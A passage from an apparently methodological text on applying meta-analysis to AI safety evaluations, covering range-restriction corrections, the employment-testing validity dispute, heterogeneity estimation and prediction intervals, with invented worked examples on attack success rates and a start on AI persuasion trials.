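On a 100-item benchmark, a model that fails one request in 200 has a 61% chance of passing every item, and a model that fails one in 20,000 has a 99.5% chance. Both will probably score 100, even though the first fails 100 times as often. Differences between models are also hidden at the other end of the scale, when a test of a dangerous capability is so hard that nearly every model scores zero.

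Thorndike's formula can't recover differences in safety between models that score at a test's ceiling. It scales up the variation in observed scores, and a saturated test has almost none. The ceiling also makes the relationship between safety and scores nonlinear, since models that differ in safety get the same score.

Applying the formula anyway can produce absurd results. Suppose a benchmark's scores had a standard deviation of 15 points among older models but have a standard deviation of only 2 points among 30 current models, and the current models' scores correlate at 0.10 with some outcome. With U = 7.5, the corrected correlation is 0.60. The 95% interval runs from about −0.26 to 0.46 before correction and from −0.90 to 0.97 after it. The data are compatible with almost any relationship, but a table that listed only the corrected correlation would suggest a strong one.

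If a harder test spreads the models out, the old test was saturated. If the models still score alike on a harder test that separates other models at that level, they probably are alike. Three of the HELM Safety datasets have an average pass rate above 0.9, so harder items would be more useful there than any correction.

### The dispute over employment tests

Personnel psychologists have argued for decades about how much range restriction to assume, and the argument has become sharper since 2022. The recent dispute is largely about Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary of selection methods, which other researchers have cited more than 6,500 times. Schmidt and Hunter estimated the validity of general mental ability tests at 0.51. Validity here means the correlation between test scores and job performance among applicants, corrected for unreliable performance ratings and range restriction.

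Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that such meta-analyses had substantially overcorrected. They accepted the formulas but objected to the values of U that analysts put into them.

Ideally, an analyst would correct each study with its own U. Few studies report one, so analysts averaged U over those that did and applied the average to the rest. This works if the studies that report U are typical, but Sackett and colleagues pointed out that they aren't. Calculating U requires the standard deviation among applicants, which is available only from studies that tested applicants. In about 80% of the studies in these meta-analyses, researchers had tested current employees, whom the company had nearly always hired by some means other than the test. Restriction in those studies is indirect and, Sackett and colleagues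 argued, usually small.

The amount follows from a short formula. If c is the correlation between the test and whatever the company hired on, and v is the standard deviation of that hiring variable among employees divided by its standard deviation among applicants, then the same ratio for the test is

√(1 − c²(1 − v²)).

When a company hires the top 30% of applicants, v is about 0.52. If it hired on the test itself, c is 1 and the spread of employees' test scores is about half that of applicants' scores. That ratio is 0.80 when c is 0.70, and 0.90 when c is 0.50. Sackett and colleagues say that different kinds of selection method almost always correlate below 0.50. They therefore made no correction where they saw no sound basis for one, because they preferred underestimating validity slightly to overestimating it by a lot.

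| Selection method | Validity in the 1998 summary | Validity in the 2022 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample tests | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General mental ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Some of these changes come from newer data rather than from range restriction. But the revision by Sackett and colleagues reversed the long-standing conclusion that mental ability tests should be central to most hiring.

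The old figure of 0.51 depended heavily on how Hunter estimated the spread of applicants' scores in studies of the US Department of Labor's aptitude battery. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, explain that he had no data on applicants, so he pooled employees from many different jobs and treated them as the applicant pool. The pooled standard deviation was about 50% larger than the average within a single job, so the ratio of the employ
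standard deviation to the supposed applicant one was 0.67.

Two other researchers later reanalyzed the technical reports and got a ratio of 0.77. Applicants for a particular job vary about 10% less than the workforce as a whole, and allowing for this raises the ratio to 0.86. In a newer set of studies of the same battery, the estimated applicant spread was only 6% larger than the employees'. Case II would raise an observed correlation of 0.30 to about 0.42 with Hunter's ratio, 0.34 with the adjusted ratio of 0.86, and 0.32 with the newer data.

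Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, disputed how rare serious range restriction is among current employees. They argued that a correlation of 0.90 between a test and the basis for hiring is not implausible, and that hiring 30% of applicants or fewer is not extreme. They also argued that the revision understated the damage to validity because it used the Case IV correction formula to calculate it.

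Dunbar and Linn's older example suggests that the critics are right to worry about this last point. Case IV measures restriction only by the ratio of standard deviations on the test. In the table of hired applicants above, where the two tests correlate at 0.50, hiring the top 30% on the first test narrows the spread on the second by only about 10%. But the second test's correlation with performance falls from 0.45 to 0.33, and Case II would restore it only to 0.36. The correlation falls by more than the narrower spread implies because the first test also predicts performance. The usual loss is probably smaller, since real hiring doesn't select so strictly from the top and a validity of 0.50 for the old method is higher than any in the revised list.

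Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) objected in a separate commentary, *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, that making no correction amounts to assuming that U equals 1 for every test in every study of employees. They cite average ratios of about 0.70 for cognitive tests and 0.90 for personality tests. They would rather use the national standard deviation of applicants, reduced to allow for the narrower pool in each job. Sackett and colleagues answered that they support correction when the necessary information exists, but they doubt that it usually does.

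Both sides also cited evidence on whether studies of applicants and employees give similar uncorrected correlations. Oh and colleagues quoted a 1984 meta-analysis as finding them roughly equal. Sackett and colleagues replied that the rest of the quoted sentence supports their side. The average correlation for ability tests was 0.34 in studies of employees, 0.30 in studies of applicants where the employer ignored the test scores, and 0.26 in studies of applicants where the employer used the scores in hiring. Under Case II, using the test would have to cut the spread of scores by about a quarter to lower a correlation from 0.34 to 0.26. This is decent evidence that restriction is greater when employers use the test, although the studies may have differed in other ways.

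Kulikowski (2023) argued in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* that cognitive ability affects who gets a job even if nobody tests it. Employers ask for degrees and hold interviews, both of which are related to cognitive ability, and people tend to move into jobs that suit their abilities. This is surely true, but some of that sorting happens before anyone applies, which makes applicants more alike in ability than the general population. Whether an analyst should correct for this depends on whether the conclusion is about applicants or the general population.

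Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, describe a case where the wider group was a reasonable choice. State employment offices used the aptitude battery to direct unemployed people to suitable jobs, and recently laid-off workers probably resembled the workforce as a whole. Correcting to the national workforce therefore gave those offices the estimate they needed, but an employer choosing among its own applicants needs a different one. Cucina and Hayes also note that a National Academy of Sciences report discussed this problem in 1989, so it had not gone as unnoticed as Sackett and colleagues described.

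More recent data point to lower validity. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, with a total of 40,740 people. The average correlation between mental ability and job performance was 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after. The researchers corrected for range restriction only in the studies of applicants, so critics of the 2022 revision have the same objection to this estimate. But the uncorrected value is so low that it would take an implausibly large U to bring it near 0.51.

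The argument has not ended, and six of the critics published *In defence of cognitive ability testing* in September 2025. Sackett and colleagues seem right that analysts shouldn't take U from one kind of study and apply it to another. The critics have a good case that failing to correct can also be a substantial error. The disagreement persists mainly because most of the original studies never recorded how the employees had been hired.

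### Choosing a population of models

An analyst of AI evaluations could easily repeat the mistake that Sackett and colleagues criticized. Public leaderboards are the obvious source for the standard deviation of scores among models, and they tend to cover the widest range. Using that standard deviation to correct a study of frontier models would give a very large U. The corrected correlation would describe the leaderboard's models, which may not be the ones people are worried about.

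Even in hiring, the reference population has to be defined. Schoen asks whether it includes everyone who saw the advertisement, everyone who applied, or only the applicants the employer seriously considered. Each group has a different standard deviation. Still, an employer can pick one group, test it, and expect next year's applicants to be fairly similar.

That expectation holds only for a while. In *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, Steel and Fariborzi (2024) found that applicants for the same occupation had become more alike over four waves of data. They attribute this to rising education. When recent applicants are the reference population, range restriction corrections are now minimal in about 75% of cases. They conclude that many published estimates are out of date or will become so. The population of AI models can change as much in months, as companies release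 new models and withdraw old ones.

It is also not obvious what to count as a model. On a leaderboard open to anyone, a contributor might upload 500 slightly altered copies of one weak model. This would change the standard deviation, and therefore every corrected correlation, without changing the risks from AI. Weighting models by how many people use them would solve that problem, but then a few popular models would dominate the result.

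The choice of reference population can matter more than the data. The table again uses the correlation of 0.30 among frontier models whose scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. All the standard deviations in the table are made up.

| Reference population | Standard deviation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models on one date | 5 points | 0.30 |
| All models released in the past year | 10 points | 0.53 |
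| All open-weight models ever released | 15 points | 0.69 |

Nobody can call one of these correlations the true one without saying which models the conclusion is about.

Safety researchers often want to draw conclusions about models that don't exist yet, but the standard deviation of a future population can't be measured, so U would be a guess. The correction is also valid only if the same linear relationship holds beyond the current models. An employer could check that assumption by hiring a few low-scoring applicants and seeing how they perform, but nobody can test next year's models, which may be more capable than any in the sample and may behave differently. Predicting their behaviour is forecasting, and calling the result a correction would hide how uncertain it is.

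A reference population is defensible if it is a dated list that fits a particular decision. For example, a regulator might ask about every general-purpose model that the ten largest developers offered to the public on a certain day. Evaluators can often test every model on such a list. Researchers who want to correlate two benchmarks can then run both on all the models and need no correction for range restriction. Personnel researchers don't have this option, because an employer never sees the job performance of people it didn't hire.

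The correction is more useful when the outcome exists only for released models, as with incidents reported by users. A developer that kept the benchmark scores of all its release candidates could calculate U from them, much as an employer does from its applicants' scores. The developer would also have to show that it hadn't trained the failing candidates to pass. An outside meta-analyst will rarely have either the candidates' scores or the records of how they were trained.

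Regression slopes are a partial alternative. Under Thorndike's assumptions, direct restriction on the benchmark leaves the slope unchanged, so a finding such as "two fewer incidents for every ten points" can be compared between narrow and wide samples. But in Dunbar and Linn's simulation, keeping only the cases with the best outcomes flattened the slope, as did selecting on a third variable. A study that included only models with reported incidents could flatten the slope in a similar way.

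### Results that are not correlations

The range restriction correction does not apply to a single model's attack success rate. If 300 of 1,000 attacks on a model succeed, the rate is 30% no matter which other models were tested. Thorndike's formula corrects a correlation between two measures across several models, whereas an attack success rate is one measure of one model. If the requests in the test are unrepresentative, evaluators can instead weight them by how often they occur in use.

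Selection can change the average rate across several models, though not through the spread of scores. Suppose a company trains ten candidates with success rates of 5%, 10%, 15% and so on up to 50%, and releases the five safest. The released models average 15%, and all ten average 27.5%. The 15% average is the right one for the public's exposure to the released models, while the 27.5% average describes what the company's training tends to produce. Thorndike's formula can't convert one average into the other.

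In trials with human participants, standardized differences depend on how much the participants vary. If access to a model adds 10 points to participants' grades, the standardized difference is 0.50 among novices whose grades have a standard deviation of 20, and 0.25 in a more varied group with a standard deviation of 40. A meta-analyst can make the two trials comparable by dividing each raw difference by the standard deviation in one reference group, such as adults with no laboratory training. That group is much easier to define than the population of all AI models, and it changes more slowly.

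## Combining results and estimating heterogeneity

After choosing comparable results and correcting them, an analyst still has to estimate the average of the true results and how much the true results vary, which meta-analysts call heterogeneity. Morris (2023), in *Meta-Analysis in Organizational Research*, complains that most meta-analyses focus on the average even when the results vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any single study.

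Large effects in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, gave GPT-5.2 science problems with and without ten solved examples. The examples lowered its accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points on average, but accuracy fell by 15.7 points in economics and rose by 13.3 in geoscience.

### The Hunter–Schmidt steps on five correlations

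In an invented example, five studies each correlate models' scores on a refusal benchmark with their resistance to red teaming. The benchmark has a reliability of 0.80 and the red-teaming measure 0.60. Dividing each correlation by √(0.80 × 0.60), or 0.693, corrects it for random error.

| Study | Number of models | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
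| B | 30 | 0.70 | 1.01 |
| C | 25 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| D | 40 | 0.75 | 1.08 |
| E | 15 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

Hunter and Schmidt begin with what they call a bare-bones meta-analysis, which deals only with sampling error. It takes four steps:

1. Average the observed correlations, weighting each by its number of models N. The mean r̄ is ΣNr/ΣN = 64/130, or 0.49.
2. Calculate the variance of the observed correlations with the same weights: ΣN(r − r̄)²/ΣN = 0.0715.
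3. Estimate how much variance sampling error alone would produce. With an average of 26 models per study, this is (1 − r̄²)²/(26 − 1) = 0.0230.
4. Subtract. The remaining variance is 0.0485, and its square root, 0.22, is the estimated standard deviation of the correlations without sampling error.

Sampling error explains 32% of the observed variance here, compared with 98% in Schmidt's sixteen organizations.

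The psychometric step divides the mean and the standard deviation by 0.693, which raises the mean from 0.49 to 0.71 and the standard deviation from 0.22 to 0.32. An analyst who had also chosen a reference population would correct for range restriction at this point.

The choice of weights in step 1 can bias the mean correlation. Many meta-analysts weight each correlation by its precision, which they calculate from the correlation itself. But the formula for sampling variance gives smaller values for larger correlations, so studies that happen to find large correlations get extra weight. *Reducing the biases of the conventional meta analysis of correlations* traces the bias of conventional methods to this link between a correlation and its variance, and finds the Hunter–Schmidt approach less biased. In the example, precision weights would give a mean of 0.65 instead of 0.49, because studies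 B and D would carry 83% of the weight.

If each study reports its own reliabilities, the analyst can correct the correlations one at a time. The analyst also has to divide each study's sampling variance by the product of the two reliabilities, which makes it larger. *Hunter and Schmidt Method*, a guide for the widely used statistics package metafor, illustrates this with 160 correlations between employment interviews and job performance, using invented reliabilities because the data set has none. The correction raises the mean from 0.20 to 0.27 and the standard deviation of the true correlations from 0.13 to 0.18, so correcting for measurement error can make a set of studies look more varied.

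If only some studies report reliabilities, the analyst can work from their distribution. Call the attenuation factor A, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If A is unrelated to the true correlation, then approximately

variance of true correlations = (observed variance − sampling variance − mean true correlation² × variance of A) / (mean of A)².

In the invented data, A is 0.693 in every study, so its variance is zero and the formula again gives 0.32². Morris warns that estimates of variance are especially unreliable when A and the true correlation are related. That could easily happen with AI benchmarks, since a careful laboratory might write a test that is both more reliable and better at predicting behaviour.

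### A credibility interval that passes 1

An 80% credibility interval is the range that should contain the middle 80% of the true correlations, assuming that they follow a normal distribution. It is the corrected mean plus or minus 1.28 standard deviations:

0.71 ± 1.28 × 0.32 = 0.30 to 1.12.

No correlation can exceed 1. A normal curve with this mean and standard deviation puts 18% of the true correlations above 1, so at least one of the inputs or assumptions is wrong.

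The reliabilities are the first thing to question, because correcting studies B and D individually gives correlations above 1. If the true reliabilities were 0.90 and 0.80, the mean would be 0.58 and the interval would run from 0.25 to 0.91. The errors in the two measures may also be related, perhaps because one judge scored both, and the correction would then be too large whatever the reliabilities. The assumption of a normal distribution is also doubtful, because two of the correlations are at least 0.70 and the other three are 0.40 or less, which looks more like two kinds of study than a single population. Finally, five studies give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

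Cutting the interval off at 1 would make the table look respectable but would not fix the problem. Finding out what studies B and D have in common would be more useful.

A confidence interval, unlike a credibility interval, measures how precisely the studies have estimated the mean. The standard error of the corrected mean is √(0.0715/5)/0.693, or 0.17, so an 80% confidence interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.93. With 500 studies that varied in the same way, the confidence interval would shrink to 0.69–0.73, but the credibility interval would still run from 0.30 to 1.12 because adding studies doesn't make the true correlations more alike.

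In the interview data, the 95% confidence interval for the uncorrected mean is 0.14 to 0.26, so the average interview clearly predicts performance. The 80% credibility interval from the same output is wider, at 0.03 to 0.37, so some kinds of interview may be nearly useless.

Credibility intervals are too narrow when there are few studies, because they are calculated as if the estimated mean and standard deviation were exact. (They are different from Bayesian credible intervals.) Morris describes nine validity studies with a mean of 0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.11. The published credibility interval is 0.08 to 0.31, but the lower limit should be 0.03 given those figures. A method that allows for uncertainty in both estimates gave an interval of −0.03 to 0.46.

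### Five laboratories test one model

Hunter and Schmidt's formulas for correlations don't apply to rates, but the usual random-effects model has the same logic. In this model, each observed result is the study's true result plus sampling error, and the true results are draws from a distribution with variance τ².

Suppose five laboratories each test the same model and count harmful responses. Rates can't go below 0 or above 1, so analysts often work with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which have no limits. If h of n responses are harmful, the sampling variance of the log-odds is approximately

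v = 1/h + 1/(n − h).

| Laboratory | Harmful responses | Rate | Log-odds | v | Weight if τ² = 0 | Weight with τ² = 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 100 | 12% | −1.99 | 0.095 | 12% | 19% |
| 2 | 30 of 200 | 15% | −1.73 | 0.039 | 28% | 22% |
| 3 | 5 of 100 | 5% | −2.94 | 0.211 | 5% | 16% |
| 4 | 45 of 150 | 30% | −0.85 | 0.032 | 35% | 22% |
| 5 | 20 of 200 | 10% | −2.20 | 0.056 | 20% | 21% |

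The calculation starts by assuming that the laboratories don't truly differ. With weights w = 1/v, the mean log-odds is −1.61, which corresponds to a rate of 17%. Cochran's Q adds up the squared distances from this mean, each multiplied by its weight:

Q = Σw(y − mean)² = 34.9,

where y is a laboratory's log-odds. If sampling error were the only source of variation, Q would average k − 1 for k laboratories, which is 4 here. A value as high as 34.9 would then occur less than once in a million times. Laboratory 4 contributes 18.4 of the total and laboratory 3 another 8.4.

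I² is the share of Q in excess of what sampling error would produce:

I² = (Q − (k − 1))/Q = 30.9/34.9 = 89%.

To get the size of the differences, the DerSimonian–Laird method asks what value of τ² would make the expected Q equal to the observed one. The answer is

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw) = 30.9/67.1 = 0.46.

Its square root, τ, is 0.68 on the log-odds scale. If the middle laboratory has a true rate of 13%, laboratories one standard deviation above and below it would have rates of 23% and 7%.

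The analyst now recalculates the mean with weights of 1/(v + τ²). These weights are much more even, because a laboratory with a large sample still represents only one way of running the test. The new mean is −1.88, with a standard error of 0.33 (1/√Σw, where w is now the new weights). Converting the mean and the mean ± 1.96 standard errors back to rates gives a pooled rate of 13%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 22%. This interval is too narrow for so few laboratories. Morris recommends the Hartung–Knapp adjustment, which recalculates the standard error from the observed scatter and replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier. The adjusted interval is 6% to 28%.

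The 13% is the median laboratory's rate. The average rate across laboratories would be about 15%, because converting from log-odds to rates stretches the high side of the distribution more than the low side.

A prediction interval estimates what the next similar laboratory would find. It combines the variation between laboratories with the uncertainty in the mean:

−1.88 ± 3.18 × √(0.46 + 0.33²).

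The multiplier of 3.18 comes from a t distribution with k − 2 = 3 degrees of freedom. Converted to rates, the interval is 1% to 63%. This range is for the next laboratory's true rate, which it would find with unlimited attempts. To get the range for the rate it would observe in 100 attempts, the analyst adds the sampling variance of those attempts under the square root, which raises the upper limit to 67%.

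The next laboratory's rate could easily fall outside the pooled result's range of 7% to 22%, as the rates from two of the five laboratories in the example do.

The prediction interval would stay fairly wide even with far more data. With 50 laboratories and the same τ², the confidence interval for the middle rate would be about 11% to 16%, and the prediction interval would still be 4% to 38%.

The random-effects model treats the five studies, and the next laboratory's, as random draws from a population of possible studies. Morris reports the statistician Douglas Bonett's objection that no such population is well defined and nobody samples from it. The usual defence is that the studies must come from some population, even if nobody can fully describe it. In practice, the 1% to 63% range applies to laboratories that choose their prompts, judges and software much as these five did, not to a government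 team with a new attack.

### Why a high I² can go with small differences

An I² of 89% sounds as if the laboratories differ enormously. But I² compares the true differences with the sampling error, so it depends on how many attempts each laboratory made. Roughly,

I² = τ² / (τ² + typical sampling variance).

Suppose true rates vary around 20% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, which hardly matters for most decisions. If each laboratory makes 100 attempts, the sampling error has a standard deviation of four points and I² is about 6%. If each makes 100,000 attempts, I² is about 98%. If the true rates instead have a standard deviation of eight points, which matters a lot, and each laboratory makes 100 attempts, I² is 80%. An analyst who went by I² would therefore worry more about the one-point spread measured with 100,000 attempts than about the eight-point spread measured with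 100.

Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008) showed this in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*, using 70 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks. They kept the model's true variation fixed and simulated the same trials with more patients.

| Size of trials | I² | Estimated τ² |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19% | 0.018 |
| 4 times larger | 29% | 0.008 |
| 16 times larger | 85% | 0.027 |
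| 64 times larger | 96% | 0.028 |

The estimates of τ² varied by chance, while I² rose towards 100%. In a separate sample of real meta-analyses, I² also rose with the size of the studies, even after Rücker and colleagues adjusted for τ.

Automated evaluation makes this worse because a laboratory can run a hundred thousand prompts in an afternoon. Many reviewers still use cutoffs such as 50% to decide whether heterogeneity is substantial. The 2026 review *From Five‐Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity* concludes that such fixed thresholds have no theoretical justification. Yet the survey *What can we learn from 1,000 meta-analyses across 10 different disciplines?* found that only 26% of meta-analyses report τ or τ².

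A significance test based on Q often misses real differences when there are few studies, and can detect trivial ones when there are many large studies. For a decision about a model, it would be better to settle in advance how large a difference between laboratories would matter, and then compare τ or the prediction interval with that threshold.

### How little five laboratories reveal about τ²

τ² is a variance, and five observations say little about a variance. One way to get a confidence interval is to recalculate Q with weights of 1/(v + τ²) for many candidate values of τ² and keep those that give a plausible Q. In the example, this gives a 95% interval for τ² of 0.12 to 4.7. At the low end, about two thirds of laboratories would have true rates between 10% and 18%. At the high end, the range would be roughly 2% to 57%.

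A single laboratory can also account for most of the estimated heterogeneity. Without laboratory 4, τ² falls from 0.46 to 0.09 and I² from 89% to 55%. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, a review of studies mostly from psychology, warns that its own heterogeneity estimates can be highly sensitive to outliers.

Statisticians have proposed many estimators of τ². These are the results of four of them on the five laboratories:

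| Estimator | τ² |
|---|---|
| Hunter–Schmidt (observed variance minus average sampling variance) | 0.33 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.35 |
| DerSimonian–Laird | 0.46 |
| Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) | 0.46 |

The maximum likelihood estimate is the τ² that makes the observed results most probable, assuming the true results are normally distributed. It is too low on average because the laboratories' results always lie closer to their own mean than to the true mean. REML accounts for the mean also being an estimate, much as dividing by k − 1 instead of k does for an ordinary variance. DerSimonian–Laird requires only the value of Q, and its close agreement with REML here is partly due to chance.

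According to Morris, the methods usually give similar results, the Hunter–Schmidt estimator tends to underestimate heterogeneity, and REML performs consistently well. Psychometric corrections usually change the results far more than the choice of estimator does, which is why the Hunter–Schmidt method remained popular despite its bias. Analysts can now also use REML with correlations they have already corrected.

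A Bayesian analysis adds outside information about τ through a prior distribution and averages over plausible values of τ instead of choosing one. Suppose the prior is the positive half of a normal curve. If it puts 95% of its probability on values of τ below about 1, the prediction interval for the next laboratory is about 3% to 41%. If it puts 95% below about 2, the interval is about 2% to 52%. Both are narrower than 1% to 63% because the prior makes unlikely the extreme values of τ that data from five laboratories can't exclude.

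A prior is most convincing when it comes from many earlier meta-analyses of similar questions. Safety evaluators don't yet have the collections of meta-analyses that medical researchers have, so a Bayesian interval from five laboratories mostly reflects how much variation the analyst expected. Reporting the results under two or three priors at least shows how much the interval depends on that expectation.

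### Measurement problems that look like heterogeneity

Some of the variation that τ² measures may be unrelated to the models. Wiernik and Dahlke (2020), in *Obtaining Unbiased Results in Meta-Analysis*, point out that most published meta-analyses account only for sampling error, although measurement error and selection also create variation between studies.

Differences in reliability alone can make a constant correlation appear to vary across studies. Suppose the true correlation between two benchmarks is 0.70 in every study. In half the studies both measures have a reliability of 0.90, and in the other half both have a reliability of 0.50. With unlimited samples, the observed correlations would be 0.63 and 0.35. An analyst who divided every observed correlation by the average attenuation factor of 0.70 would get the right mean, 0.70, but a standard deviation of 0.20 and an 80% credibility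 interval from 0.44 to 0.96. Correcting each study with its own reliabilities would reduce the standard deviation to zero.

Measurement unreliability can't fully explain the five correlations at the start. The reliabilities would have to multiply to 0.02 to shrink a true correlation of 0.71 to the 0.10 in study A.

Judges have the same effect on rates. Suppose a model gives harmful responses 10% of the time in each of four laboratories, and every laboratory's judge catches 90% of them, but the judges differ in specificity.

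| Specificity | Observed rate |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 14% |
| 0.90 | 18% |
| 0.80 | 27% |

Differences between the judges alone give these rates a standard deviation of about 0.52 on the log-odds scale, which is three quarters of the τ in the five-laboratory example.

A wrong correction can create heterogeneity where there was none. Suppose three laboratories use the same judge, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, and all observe a rate of 18%. If each takes the judge's specificity from a different publication, and the publications give 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, the corrected rates are 4%, 10% and 15%.

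It can also hide real differences. The two systems in the discussion of judge errors had true rates of 5% and 15%, which appeared as 14% and 22%. If an analyst wrongly assumed that the judge's specificity was 0.82 for the second system, its corrected rate would be 6%, and the two systems would look almost equally safe.

Even a correct adjustment can inflate τ² if the analyst keeps the sampling variances of the unadjusted rates. The scatter that the adjustment adds then counts as true variation between laboratories.

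*Reproducibility of individual effect sizes in meta-analyses in psychology* explains that errors that vary randomly between studies mostly raise the estimate of heterogeneity, while an error shared by every study mostly shifts the average. A low τ² is therefore not evidence that the judges are accurate. If all five laboratories used the same overly strict judge, their results could agree closely and all be too high.

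### Explaining differences with meta-regression

Meta-regression tries to explain heterogeneity with known features of the studies, which analysts call moderators. For attack success rates, a simple version is

true log-odds = b₀ + b₁ × (judge) + b₂ × ln(attempts per request) + u,

where u is the variation that the moderators leave unexplained. If the residual τ², the variance of u, is much smaller than the original τ², the moderators account for much of the spread.

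The number of attempts per request can have a large effect. The earlier rise from 5% for one attempt to 64% for twenty is a shift of 3.5 on the log-odds scale, about five times the τ in the five-laboratory example. The shift varies between sets of requests, so a single coefficient adjusts for it only crudely. It is better for all laboratories to report single-attempt rates.

The test date can matter because a company may change a model without changing its name. Such a change produces a sudden jump in results, which a linear trend would fit poorly. Test software could affect the results through the system prompt, the randomness setting or the length at which it cuts off responses.

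Suppose laboratories 2 and 4, with rates of 15% and 30%, used one judge and the other three used another. Adding the judge to the model lowers τ² from 0.46 to 0.23, so the judge seems to explain half the heterogeneity. The estimated odds of a harmful verdict are 2.8 times as high with the first judge, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 14, so the judges may not differ.

There are ten ways to pick two laboratories out of five, so an analyst who tries the judge, the date, the software and the attack will probably find a feature that separates the high rates from the low ones by chance. A common guideline is to have at least ten studies before testing any moderator. *Intervention Programs Targeting the Mental Health, Professional Burnout, and/or Wellbeing*, a review of programmes for teachers, cites this guideline to explain why planned meta-regressions were dropped.

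Heterogeneity can remain unexplained even with many studies. *Learning study similarity to investigate heterogeneity in meta-analysis using LLMs* (Panagiotopoulou, Binder and Evrenoglou, 2026) reanalyzed 58 studies that compared the IQs of children born very early and at full term. Accounting for the most important known study features lowered τ² only from 0.11 to 0.08. The researchers then grouped the studies by how similar a language model judged them to be. One group had a τ² of 0.06, but the other two had 0.11 and 0.15, no lower than in the full set.

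A moderator's apparent effect can also come from another variable that is correlated with it. Laboratories with strict judges may also have stronger attackers, and meta-regression can't separate the two effects if they always occur together. If the laboratories have kept the models' responses, AI evaluators can measure the difference between strict and lenient judges directly by having both score every response. Medical researchers rarely have this option.

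Jang and colleagues' result is more convincing than one based on five laboratories because they planned the comparison. They used 12 tasks in each of five sciences, and the examples lowered accuracy in economics and raised it in geoscience for all four models they tested.

### How prediction intervals have performed

A 95% prediction interval should contain about 95% of later results. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) checked this against two large replication projects in infant psychology. ManyBabies 1 tested whether infants prefer the exaggerated speech that adults use with babies, and ManyBabies 4 tested whether they prefer characters who help others. The lead researcher made the forecasts without seeing either project's results, although both projects were already complete.

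For each new result, the standard interval was

forecast ± t × √(τ² + squared standard error of the forecast + sampling variance of the new result).

The next table shows how these intervals did without moderators or any correction for selective publication. Effects are standardized differences.

| | ManyBabies 1 | ManyBabies 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier results in the meta-analysis | 51 | 138 |
| Average effect in the meta-analysis | 0.69 | 0.33 |
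| New results | 104 | 33 |
| New results inside the 95% interval | 100% | 85% |
| Average width of the interval | 2.56 | 2.79 |
| New results below the forecast | 89% | 61% |

The forecast was too high for 89% of the new results in ManyBabies 1, and the intervals contained 100% of them only because they were so wide. An interval of that width around 0.69 would run from about −0.6 to 2.0, or from a fairly strong preference for ordinary speech to a very large preference for baby talk. When Li and colleagues corrected for selective publication, the forecast was too high for only 53% of the results.

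In ManyBabies 4, five of the 33 results fell outside their intervals, when one or two would be expected. The laboratories all followed the same protocol and showed the same videos, but their results still varied more than the meta-analysis predicted. Li and colleagues suspect unmeasured causes. This is discouraging for safety evaluators who hope a shared protocol will make their results agree.

These percentages are less reliable than 137 new results might suggest, because the study is closer to two tests of the method than to 137. All the results in a project share one forecast and one estimate of τ², so an error in either affects every interval in that project.

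Meta-regression didn't improve the forecasts much. In ManyBabies 1, adding the infants' age, the language and the experimental method raised the average error of the forecasts from 0.42 to 0.61. In ManyBabies 4, meta-regression made the standard intervals contain every result, but only by widening them to 6.3, too wide to be useful for an effect that averaged 0.33. In simulations, moderators improved the forecasts only if they really explained variation in the earlier studies and varied among the new ones.

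The smallest meta-analysis that Li and colleagues simulated had 20 studies, so their results don't show that the interval in the laboratory example, which is based on five, is reliable.

They suggest that replication projects vary a few chosen features across sites instead of standardizing everything. For AI evaluations, a group of laboratories could agree on the requests and randomly assign each laboratory one of two judges and one of two attempt limits. This would separate the effects of the judge and attempt limit from those of each laboratory's other practices, so researchers could use the pooled data to estimate how much of τ² comes from each.

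## Pooled trials of AI persuasion and biological assistance

Experiments with human participants suit meta-analysis better than attack success rates do, because each experiment compares two groups under the same protocol and gives a difference that an analyst can standardize. Researchers have run such experiments on two dangerous AI capabilities, persuading people and helping novices with laboratory biology.

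### Twelve comparisons of AI and human persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, December 2025) covers experiments that directly compared AI and human persuaders. The search, which ended on 22 May 2025, found 112 distinct records. Seven studies with a total of 17,422 participants met the criteria, and they provided 12 standardized differences, with positive values meaning that the AI was more persuasive.

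The average difference was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), so neither side had a clear advantage on average. But I², the share of variation not due to sampling error, was 76%. If the 12 results are about equally precise, τ is roughly 0.11, and the true result of a similar new study would probably fall between about −0.2 and 0.3, so either side could have a modest advantage.

Correcting for unreliable outcome measures hardly changes the average. If reliability were only 0.50, dividing by its square root would raise the average from 0.02 to 0.03 and widen the interval to −0.07 to 0.13. Random error shrinks a difference without reversing it, so unreliability can't explain why AI does better in some studies and humans in others.

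The studies also measured different kinds of outcomes. Most measured attitudes, but one recorded whether people followed advice in a quiz, and another asked how effective people found a message. Someone can rate a message as highly effective without changing their mind, so correcting for reliability does not make these measures equivalent.

### Three moderators and seven papers

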